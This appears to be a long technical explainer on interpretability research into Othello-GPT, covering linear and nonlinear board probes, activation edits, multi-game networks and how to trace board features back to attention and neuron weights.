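# Tracing a transformer's internal world state from activations to weights

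## Othello-GPT and what a full trace would have to show

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, is usually trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequence often implies a situation, called the world state, without describing it directly. For example, a list of chess moves determines where every piece stands, and a list of turns through a city determines which corner the traveller has reached. Researchers have found that some transformers trained only on such lists compute an internal record of the world state. Tracing that record means finding where it is in the network, which parts of the network produce it and depend on it, and which weights (the numbers set by training) make them do so.

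Most of this work concerns one small network, Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and its predictions were nearly always legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the puzzle as a story. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many games it starts calling out moves itself, and almost all of them are legal. The crow may have picked up statistical patterns in the lists of moves, or it may be keeping track of the board. In the story, someone finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the position, which supports the second explanation.

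### The game

In Othello, Black and White take turns on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs trapped this way, in every direction, change colour. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

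Label the rows A to H from the top and the columns 0 to 7 from the left. Here is the middle of the board at the start and after each of two moves:

```
      start       Black C3     White C2
      2 3 4       2 3 4        2 3 4
  C   . . .       . B .        W B .
  D   . W B       . B B        . W B
  E   . B W       . B W        . B W
```

Black opens on C3, trapping the white disc on D3 against the black disc on E3, so D3 turns black. White replies on C2, trapping D3 diagonally against E4, and D3 turns white again. The move list, "C3, C2", doesn't include D3, but the legal moves now depend on it. Black may play D2 because the white disc on D3 lies between D2 and the black disc on D4. If White had played C4 instead, D3 would have stayed black and D2 would be illegal.

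*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits legality into three conditions: the square is empty, the new disc flanks at least one opposing disc, and it is the mover's turn. Emptiness is easy to get from a move list because discs are never removed, so any square outside the four starting squares is empty exactly when no one has played there. Flanking is harder because it depends on the discs' colours, and a disc can change colour many times through moves made far away from it.

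*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the game as a deterministic process that updates one board configuration to the next, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. Only the current board and the player to move matter, not the rest of the history, so a programmer would keep a board and update it after every move. A network might do the same, but it might also score well with a large collection of rough rules linking earlier moves to later ones. The two can be hard to tell apart from the predictions alone.

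### What the network learned from

Othello-GPT receives each move as a token, an arbitrary symbol for one of the 60 playable squares (players never move to the four in the centre). Nothing in the input shows that C3 is next to D3. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda counts 61 tokens, including one for a pass. He explains that the network takes the first 59 moves of a game and, after each one, assigns a probability to every possible next move.

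The training set held 20 million games, and the program that generated them picked moves at random among the legal ones. This matters for what the network has to learn. As *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) points out, the ideal prediction for such data is the same probability for every legal move and none for the rest. Strategy is worthless here, so legality is all there is to learn. (Li and colleagues also trained a second network on human championship games, about 112,000 of them. It is a different model and a worse one at legality: 5.17% of its top predictions broke the rules.)

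The top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time on held-out games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since there are roughly 10^58 possible Othello games. To test for it, Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree, and trained on 20 million others. The error rate was 0.02%. Some test positions may still have occurred in training, because different move orders can lead to the same position, but the network had never received those move sequences.

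Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves and found that the total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Inside the network

Othello-GPT has about 25.3 million weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every game. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes from these weights and a particular input, so activations change from game to game.

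The central activation is the residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the move list. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the move and one for its place in the list. Then each of the eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, adds to it twice: first the output of its attention heads, then the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. The stream at position *t* after the last layer is therefore a plain sum,

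$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{7}\left(a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}\right),$$

with $a_{\ell,t}$ for the attention output of layer $\ell$ and $m_{\ell,t}$ for its MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a method for taking transformers apart on this fact. Components communicate only by adding vectors to the stream ("writing") and applying linear maps to it ("reading"), so one can ask of any vector in the stream how much each component put there.

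An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Othello-GPT has eight in each layer. A head has four weight matrices, but they act only through two products, $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$:

$$A_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_{s\le t}\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s}{\sqrt{64}}\right),\qquad \text{head}_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,x_s .$$

The QK matrix gives each pair of positions a score, and the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and determine how much position *t* takes from each position *s*. The head uses the OV matrix to compute what it copies from *s* to *t*. Both matrices are 512 × 512, but each head works internally with only 64 dimensions, so it can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

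An MLP neuron works within a single position. It has 512 read weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and 512 write weights $w_{\text{out}}$, and adds

$$\operatorname{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x_t+b)\;w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where *b* is a learned constant and GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and takes large negative ones to about zero. So a neuron is roughly a detector: when the stream points far enough along one direction, the neuron adds another. Each layer has 2,048 of them, 16,384 in all, and they hold about two thirds of the network's weights. L5N1393 means neuron 1393 of layer 5.

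The last component is the unembedding matrix, which has one 512-number vector per token. Each token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the final residual stream, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities.

This structure lets us work out connections from the weights alone. If a neuron in layer 1 writes along $w_{\text{out}}$ and a neuron in layer 5 reads along $w_{\text{in}}$, then $w_{\text{in}}\cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is the direct effect of the first on the second per unit of activation. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the game, so the weights determine the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

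A bigger problem is that features may overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly. The errors stay small if few features are active at once, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. But a component that reads one feature also picks up a bit of many others, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Nanda estimated that the board alone takes up 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, two per square, while more than 16,000 neurons share the same stream. Nanda thought superposition there very likely unless many neurons are redundant or idle, which they might be in a network this large for its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and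 colleagues, 2026) treats superposition as unproven in large language models, partly because neurons can respond to several things even when there is no shortage of dimensions. Either way, anyone reading the weights faces the problem that a small virtual weight may be a working connection or just a by-product of overlapping directions.

### Five claims

"Othello-GPT has a model of the board" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another. In order of increasing strength:

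1. The activations contain the board in readable form.
2. The network uses this record to predict moves.
3. Researchers know which heads and neurons compute the record.
4. The weights of those heads and neurons explain why they compute it.
5. Explanations of this kind, taken together, account for the network's behaviour on every input.

Researchers use probes to test whether the board can be read from the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to take activations as input and output, for instance, whether D3 is empty, black or white. As Nanda notes, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, so accuracy on new games isn't sufficient evidence that the network represents the board. The probe should therefore be simple, and it should do much worse on an untrained copy of the network, a comparison that Li and colleagues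 made. With well-chosen labels, even the simplest kind of probe recovers Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly.

A network can encode the board without using that information to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer Othello network already encodes the board in a form that simple probes can read, but only deeper networks use this encoding for their predictions. Showing that a network uses the encoding requires an intervention. In the game "C3, C2" from above, researchers can alter the activations so that the probe reports a black disc on D3 instead of a white one, then let the network continue. If the network uses the encoding, the probability it assigns to D2 should fall sharply, because D2 is illegal on the altered board. If the predictions stay the same, the probe has found a by-product that the network doesn't use to predict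 moves.

A successful edit of this sort doesn't show which components wrote the record, because it changes the record after they have written it. Finding them requires splitting the record into what each head and neuron contributed. It also requires ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average or a value from another game, and measures the effect. The result is a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out one computation. Barez and colleagues describe researchers judging circuits either on a dataset that exercises the behaviour or on one particular input. Both methods leave other inputs untested. In Othello-GPT, ablation can also make an important component look dispensable. The model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity, and Nanda saw hints that later layers compensate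 for disturbances to earlier ones.

If ablations show that a neuron helps record D3 as white, that result applies only to the games tested. It doesn't show what makes the neuron fire or whether it would fire in other games. To establish that, researchers must show that the neuron's read weights line up with what certain earlier components write, that the QK matrices of the attention heads among them pick out the right earlier moves, and that the OV matrices carry the right information across. They must then use this account to predict the neuron's activation and compare the prediction with the actual value, preferably on games chosen to make the account fail.

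Nanda's early look at the neuron L5N1393 shows how a promising reading of the weights can fall short. The read weights suggested that the neuron fires when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the mover's own, a pattern that makes C0 a legal move. Nearly all the strong activations occurred with that pattern. But the neuron's activation was negative in many positions with the pattern, and the directions for the board's contents covered only 64% of what it reads.

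Showing that a trace is complete is harder still, because a network can have more than one way of getting the answer. If Othello-GPT simply worked out the board and then applied the rules, it should have the whole board right at an earlier layer than the legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) tested this and found that late in the game, the model often has the legal moves right before the whole board. The paper concludes that the board circuit affects predictions but "does not explain the entire model". The test is somewhat strict, since it requires all 64 squares to be right, while a given move depends on only a few of them. Even so, the model may use shortcuts that bypass the board, and explaining every component that computes the board would not reveal them.

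A complete account would also have to predict the model's mistakes. If Othello-GPT only computed the board and applied the rules, it would give illegal moves no probability, but at move 58 it gives them 7.1%. Nobody can confirm that an account is complete by testing every input, since 61 tokens in 59 places make about 10^105 sequences, most of them not legal games. It is also unclear what should count as an account, because a list of all 25.3 million weights describes Othello-GPT exactly but is no use as an explanation. Elhage and colleagues met this problem with a much simpler transformer, which had one attention layer and no MLP. They could write out its behaviour as tables computed from the weights, and said they understood it as one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but it was far too large to hold in one's head.

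### Why go as far as the weights

For many purposes, it is enough to show that the board state can be read from the network's activations and that the network uses it. Researchers who want more usually care about unseen inputs. A description of activations covers only the games they ran. The weights are the same in every game, so anything that follows from the weights alone holds for all games.

Layer 0 is the clearest case. Each vector its attention heads receive encodes only a move and its place in the move list, so there are 61 × 59 = 3,599 possible vectors. A computer can calculate the attention score for every possible pair, fewer than 13 million per head, and the resulting table covers every game. This doesn't work deeper in the network, where a component's input depends on the whole game so far. There, an explanation based on weights holds for every input only if its assumptions about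 the incoming vectors also hold for every input.

Understanding the mechanism matters outside board games because, as Barez and colleagues argue, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A safety guarantee that extends beyond the tested inputs therefore needs some knowledge of the mechanism. They also warn that explanations of mechanisms are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot support such a guarantee.

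Othello-GPT is a sensible place to test how far this kind of tracing can get. Nanda made the case for it in 2023, under the heading "A Transformer Circuit Laboratory". The correct board is always available for comparison, while ground truth is rarely available for anything a language model might represent. The task is still hard enough that Nanda did not know how a transformer would solve it. Once a probe has found the board, it also serves as a checkpoint halfway through the network, so researchers can study how the network computes the board from the moves separately from how it uses the board to make predictions. Nanda acknowledged that Othello is a poor stand-in for language because it has rigid rules and a single correct world state, and called the work a bet that some principles would carry over. Nanda also asked whether it is even remotely possible to reverse-engineer the whole network.

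## Finding the board in the activations

A probe for Othello-GPT takes the residual stream at one position in the move list and sorts each square of the board into one of three classes. The simplest kind is linear. For each square *s* it has a matrix $W_s$ with three rows of 512 numbers, one row per class, and it computes

$$p_s(x)=\operatorname{softmax}(W_s\,x).$$

Each row is a direction in the stream, and the probe picks the class whose direction has the largest inner product with *x*. A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between,

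$$p_s(x)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_1\operatorname{ReLU}(W_2\,x)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases researchers fit the probe on positions whose boards they know, leave the network's own weights alone, and test the probe on positions they held back.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to sort squares into black, white and empty. These got at most 79.6% of squares right, compared with 71–73% on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network seemed to have added little. Nonlinear probes reached 98.3%, compared with about 74% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

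The problem was the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". In the game "C3, C2", the disc on D4 is black throughout, but its label is "yours" after the first move, when White is to play, and "mine" after the second, when Black is to play. With these labels, linear probes get more than 99% of squares right.

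The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classifies correctly from the stream after each layer. The last row is from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, and the others are from Li and colleagues.

| Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
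| Nonlinear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own eight-layer network for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and got almost the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8% after layer 0 to 99.5%. Both teams put linear probes with the old labels at about 75%. (The table that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg printed has the 90.9% in the same column as a 62.2% for the old labels, but the two can't come from the same point in the network. The 62.2% fits a probe on the bare input vector, which encodes only the latest move and its place in the list. Nobody could work out 90.9% of the board from that.)

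The old linear probes scored 75% by detecting which squares were occupied and little else. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, and emptiness is easy to read from the activations. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%.

They failed on colour because colour is a product. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *tm* = 1 and white when *tm* = −1. A linear probe can add *t* and *m* in any proportion, but it can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can, with just two hidden units, since

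$$tm=\operatorname{ReLU}(t+m)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-t-m)-1 .$$

The nonlinear probes probably did this. If so, the network had computed the colour except for the last small step, which the probe carried out.

How impressive 99% is depends on the baseline, and the published baselines differ. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report only about 35% for an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would score higher, so that figure must reflect how the probe was fitted more than what the network contained. The 71–73% from Li and colleagues is a fairer comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a stricter one, comparing each probe with a "floor", the score achievable from simple facts about the input. Here, those facts are where discs were placed, without any of the flips. The linear black-and-white readout scores 0.745 against a floor of 0.768, so it adds nothing. The mine-and-yours readout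 scores 0.986 against a floor of 0.808. The best possible score is 1, because the move list completely determines the board, so this readout covers about 93% of the distance from its floor to a perfect score.

These are averages over single squares, though. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean getting all 64 squares right in only 77% of positions. Accuracy also falls towards the end of the game, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg couldn't tell whether the network has trouble computing the board at that stage or no longer needs all of it.

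### Why linearity matters for a trace

The dispute over linear and nonlinear probes may look like a technicality, but tracing depends on it. Take the direction $w=w_{\text{mine}}-w_{\text{yours}}$ for D3. The stream is a sum of what the components wrote, so the readout after layer *L* is a sum as well:

$$w\cdot x_L = w\cdot x^{\text{start}}+\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\right).$$

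Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $\ell$, which can be split further into single heads and neurons. Every component thus gets a definite share of the network's answer about D3. Researchers call this direct attribution. The direction *w* has 512 coordinates, like a neuron's read and write weights, so one can compare it with them directly, without running a game.

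A nonlinear probe's output can't be divided uniquely among the attention heads that contribute to it. Suppose one head adds 3 to the input of a ReLU unit in the probe and another subtracts 2, so the unit outputs 1. Alone, the first head would produce an output of 3 and the second an output of 0, which don't add up to 1. The contribution assigned to each head also depends on which one you count first. There are conventions for dividing the credit, but the network's structure doesn't determine which one to use.

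Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that the two results are consistent, because a disc's colour is a nonlinear function of the stream while its ownership is a linear one. They compare this to a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron holding the square of a distance. One could call that neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second is more natural if the force law uses the square. So a linear probe may fail because the researcher probed for the wrong quantity, and there is no general method for finding the right one.

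### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They gave the network part of a game, chose a square and a new colour for it, and shifted the stream at the last position by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board *B′*:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal L\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures how far the probe's output is from *B′* and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. One edit was rarely enough, because later layers also draw on information that the edit didn't touch. In one game the very next layer restored the disc's old colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit layer after layer, and got the best results from editing the outputs of layers 3 to 7.

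The score counts the illegal moves among the network's *N* most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from that list, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. In another 1,000 cases, on boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because the network can't have memorized what to predict for positions that never occur.

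With linear directions, the edit is a single addition at each layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used

$$x' \leftarrow x+\alpha\,w_{s,c},$$

with $w_{s,c}$ the probe's direction for content *c* on square *s*. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. These numbers are even better than they look. The list of predictions is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move in it pushes out a legal one, and any case with a mistake counts at least 2. An average of 0.10 therefore means perfect predictions in at least 95% of cases, and 0.02 means at least 99%.

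Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed one square at a time and recorded how far the predicted move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

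The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu edited one layer at a time. They let the network process one of two possible moves, replaced the resulting board in the stream with the board the other move would have produced, and compared the predictions with those for the other move. Their edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in layers 6 and 7 had no effect, even though probes read the board there almost perfectly. This is probably because the components that use the board have already read it by then, and it stays in the stream because nothing erases it. So the components that use the board may not be in the layer where a probe works best.

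Together, the edits are strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the directions the probes found. They don't show how the network computes the board, since an edit would work equally well whether the network replayed the game move by move or added up hundreds of rough rules. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did find one clue to this computation, a separate direction for discs that the latest move flipped. The edits also don't rule out that the network uses something besides the board to make its predictions. After move 30, when the legal moves often emerge before the whole board does, edits still cut the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network evidently uses the board there, but it may not use only the board.

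### Is the board really 192 directions?

A linear probe treats the board as 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. Nothing in it connects "D3 is mine" with "D4 is mine", although both concern the same kind of ownership, or with "D3 is empty", although both concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each of the three possible contents (they call these colours), and a linear map *M* that turns the stream into a small matrix *B*, the binding matrix. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

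$$B=M(x),\qquad \text{score}_{s,c}=r_s^\top B\,f_c .$$

The idea goes back to the tensor product representations that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for vectors to store which thing goes with which. To store a board, multiply each square's vector by the vector for its contents and add up the results:

$$B=\sum_{s} r_s\,f_{y(s)}^\top ,$$

where $y(s)$ is what square *s* holds. If the square vectors are at right angles and of length 1, then $r_s^\top B$ gives back $f_{y(s)}$, because all other terms vanish. If they are only roughly at right angles, the answer comes with a little noise from other squares.

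With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per colour vector, this probe gets 99% of squares right using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Much of that saving comes from redundancy in the linear probe. A softmax over three classes doesn't change if all three scores rise by the same amount, so the linear probe needs only two directions per square, or 128 directions and 65,536 parameters in total. The rest of the saving comes from reducing those 128 dimensions to 52 × 2 = 104.

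There does seem to be some structure behind it. Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps only the most important dimensions. With as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe got 85% of squares right, and it needed about 1.5 times as many to reach 99%. The comparison slightly favours the tensor product probe, because they fitted it at its final size but cut the linear probe down after fitting it. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence of structure. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belong to neighbouring squares on the board, although the network's input contains no geometry. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations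 with random codes for the same boards, distance still explained 24%, so part of the pattern comes from which boards occur in Othello and from the form of the probe.

This probe can also be used to edit the board. To change a square's contents, Lee and colleagues compute the change in the binding matrix, $\Delta B=r_s(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})^\top$, convert it into a change in the stream with the pseudo-inverse of *M*, and add that at every layer. In tests on 1,000 samples, errors fell close to zero, even with several squares changed at once, as they did with linear edits. They tried ten strengths for each edit in each case, so the results show only that a suitable strength exists, and it may differ from case to case.

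One can also turn the tensor product probe back into linear directions, by working out the effect of each pair $r_s, f_c$ on the stream:

$$\tilde w_{s,c}=M^\top\operatorname{vec}\big(r_s f_c^\top\big),$$

where vec writes a matrix out as one long vector. These nearly match the directions of the independently trained linear probes. With 64 numbers per square vector the match is bound to be possible, since the probe then has room to give every square its own dimensions and is just the linear probe in another notation. With 56 it has to squeeze, and the match is still close.

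A trace should probably start from 128 directions rather than 192, and these are better thought of as coordinates than as parts of the network. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, and the factorisation isn't unique, because a change to the square vectors can be cancelled by a change to *M*. But the shared structure does suggest a hypothesis to test on the weights. If the network handles ownership in the same way across the board, the components that write "mine" for different squares should have something in common. Their editing method reads with *M* and writes with its pseudo-inverse, and the difference between reading and writing matters for tracing too. When directions overlap, the best direction for reading a square isn't generally the direction along which the network writes it, so comparing a neuron's write weights with a probe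 direction can understate or overstate what the neuron does.

### Networks trained on several games

Changing the rules of the game is another way to find out what the board directions represent. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on equal mixtures of two games, one of which was usually standard Othello. In the variant NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, any square next to one of the mover's own discs is a legal move, and the starting position is different. Iago keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

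If the directions were tied to one set of rules, such a network should have two unrelated sets of them. Instead, the directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip nearly coincide in early and late layers, with a cosine of about 0.95. For DelFlank the cosine is about 0.67, and a rotation of one set of directions onto the other raises it above 0.90 in most layers. For Iago it is 0.03, no better than chance, but a rotation raises it to 0.98. (A rotation chosen to fit creates some resemblance by itself. Random directions reach 0.68 this way, so that is the number to beat.)

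Interventions confirm that the resemblance affects the network's predictions. When Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one game using the other game's probe directions, the edits worked nearly as well as with the game's own directions. This held even for DelFlank, where the directions match less closely. For Iago, they fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers. When they applied it to the residual stream at any layer but the last during a standard game, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

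This is good evidence that the network represents the position and not just particular tokens, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same weights in both games. The Iago directions are almost at right angles to the standard ones, so a neuron that reads the standard board would get almost no signal from the Iago board. The network could therefore need separate components to write and read the two boards, even if they have the same shape in the residual stream.

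The mixed networks also carry a signal for which game is being played, which a probe for the board alone would miss. Many move lists are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the best prediction depends on the game. Chawla and colleagues found that the game signal comes mainly from the MLP of layer 3, one attention head in layer 4 and the MLP of layer 4. They steered these components on move lists that didn't yet settle which game it was, then measured the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games. The standard game's share of that probability went from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered one way and to 0.01 when they steered the other. Adding a similar game signal directly to the stream at layer 4 also shifted the predictions but barely changed the board that the probes read, so the same record of the board can lead to different moves depending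 on the game signal.

With DelFlank, the network doesn't keep both boards. A random DelFlank game almost never stays legal in standard Othello for more than about 12 moves, so a longer move list that is legal in both is almost certainly a standard game. On such lists, probes read the standard board with 99% accuracy after layer 4 and the DelFlank board with 67%. Steering layer 1 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. These results come from one architecture, equal mixtures of two games, and linear probes, so mixtures of many games may work differently.

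### Objections to the world-model reading

Some critics doubt that a board readable from the activations counts as a world model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board in the original experiments. The linear result largely answers this worry, because a linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, and Garg's floor shows that the placement of discs isn't enough to reach 98.6%.

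Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also object to treating probes as sufficient evidence. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and tested how well the models' internal representations could be aligned with one another. Their results supported the hypothesis, but were weaker when the models had to predict two moves instead of one. Agreement between such different models suggests that the structure comes from the game rather than from a quirk of one network. It doesn't show that each model uses its board representation to choose moves, which would still have to be tested by intervention.

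A more damaging result concerns the network trained on championship games. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that this network doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a certain move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can do well on legality and on board probes while probably relying on memorised patterns. The objection is limited because the network trained on random games doesn't fail in this way. The championship network's board was also poorer to begin with, since Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got only 90.6% of its squares right. Still, the comparison shows that a finding about one Othello network may not hold for another with the same architecture,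 and that a probe score doesn't measure whether the network updates its board correctly on unfamiliar games.

Cao and colleagues argue that a world model should also include the rules by which the board changes, which a snapshot of the squares can't reveal. They looked for signs of these rules in the activations of the network trained on random games. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones after the fact, and could distinguish between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. The stream also tends to change less than usual from one move to the next when a move is illegal, which can be detected without labels. A detector based on this ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are only correlations so far, because Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether pushing the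 activations towards a rule violation changes the network's predictions.

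## Following the board back to the weights, starting with empty squares

Probes locate the board in Othello-GPT's residual stream, and edits confirm that the network uses it. To learn how the network computes the board, researchers start from a probe direction and work backwards. They look for the components that wrote along that direction, then what those components read, and finally the weights that connect what was read to what was written. Whether a square is empty is the easiest thing to trace this way, because it depends only on whether that square appears in the list of moves.

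### Splitting the score

Let $w_q$ be the probe's "empty" direction for square *q*, so that a high value of $w_q\cdot x_t$ means the square looks empty at position *t*. After layer 0, the stream is the sum of two input vectors, eight head outputs and 2,048 neuron outputs, and the score splits in the same way:

$$w_q\cdot x_t = w_q\cdot e_{m_t}+w_q\cdot p_t+\sum_{h=0}^{7} w_q\cdot \text{head}^{h}_t+\sum_{i=0}^{2047} g_{i,t}\,\big(w_q\cdot w_{\text{out}}^{i}\big)+\text{constant}.$$

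Here $e_{m_t}$ is the learned vector for the latest move, $p_t$ is the learned vector for that move's place in the list, and $g_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron *i*. The constant comes from the biases. In any particular game, each of the 2,058 terms is a single number, and the terms and the constant add up exactly to the score. (After layer 7 there are 16,450 terms.) A negative term counts against the square being empty.

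This is the direct attribution that linear probes make possible. Language model researchers do the same with a token's unembedding vector instead of the probe direction, and call it direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) defines it for components as small as single heads and neurons.

The largest terms can leave out much of the total effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits a change of answer in two language models, Qwen and SmolLM3, into contributions from their attention heads. In Qwen, 14 heads accounted for half of the change, but it took 46 to reach 80%. In SmolLM3, the counts were 8 and 45.

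As the same paper points out, this accounting credits whichever component wrote last. Suppose someone played C3 earlier in the game, and a head in Othello-GPT copies that fact from an earlier position to the current one. The head then gets all the credit for C3 looking occupied, although the information came from C3's input vector. Tracing the information back to its source requires splitting the head's own term.

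### From a head to a table of weights

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its term splits by source position *s*:

$$w_q\cdot\text{head}^h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\;\big(w_q^\top W^h_{OV}\,x_s\big).$$

The attention share $A^h_{t,s}$ is how much the head takes from position *s*, and the bracket is how much the vector there would add to the score if the head took all of it. In layer 0 the vector $x_s$ is just $e_{m_s}+p_s$, the move played at *s* plus its place in the list. (Layer normalisation rescales it first. That complication can wait.)

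The attention shares depend on the game. But the part of the bracket that comes from the move doesn't, so we can calculate it without running the network at all:

$$V^h_{q,m}=w_q^\top W^h_{OV}\,e_m .$$

This is a virtual weight with a move at one end and a probe direction at the other. With 60 moves, 60 playable squares and eight heads, there are 28,800 such weights. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the language-model version, which has tokens at both ends. The matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ gives how much attending to each token changes the score of every token, where $W_E$ holds the input vectors and $W_U$ the unembedding vectors. A second matrix, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens.

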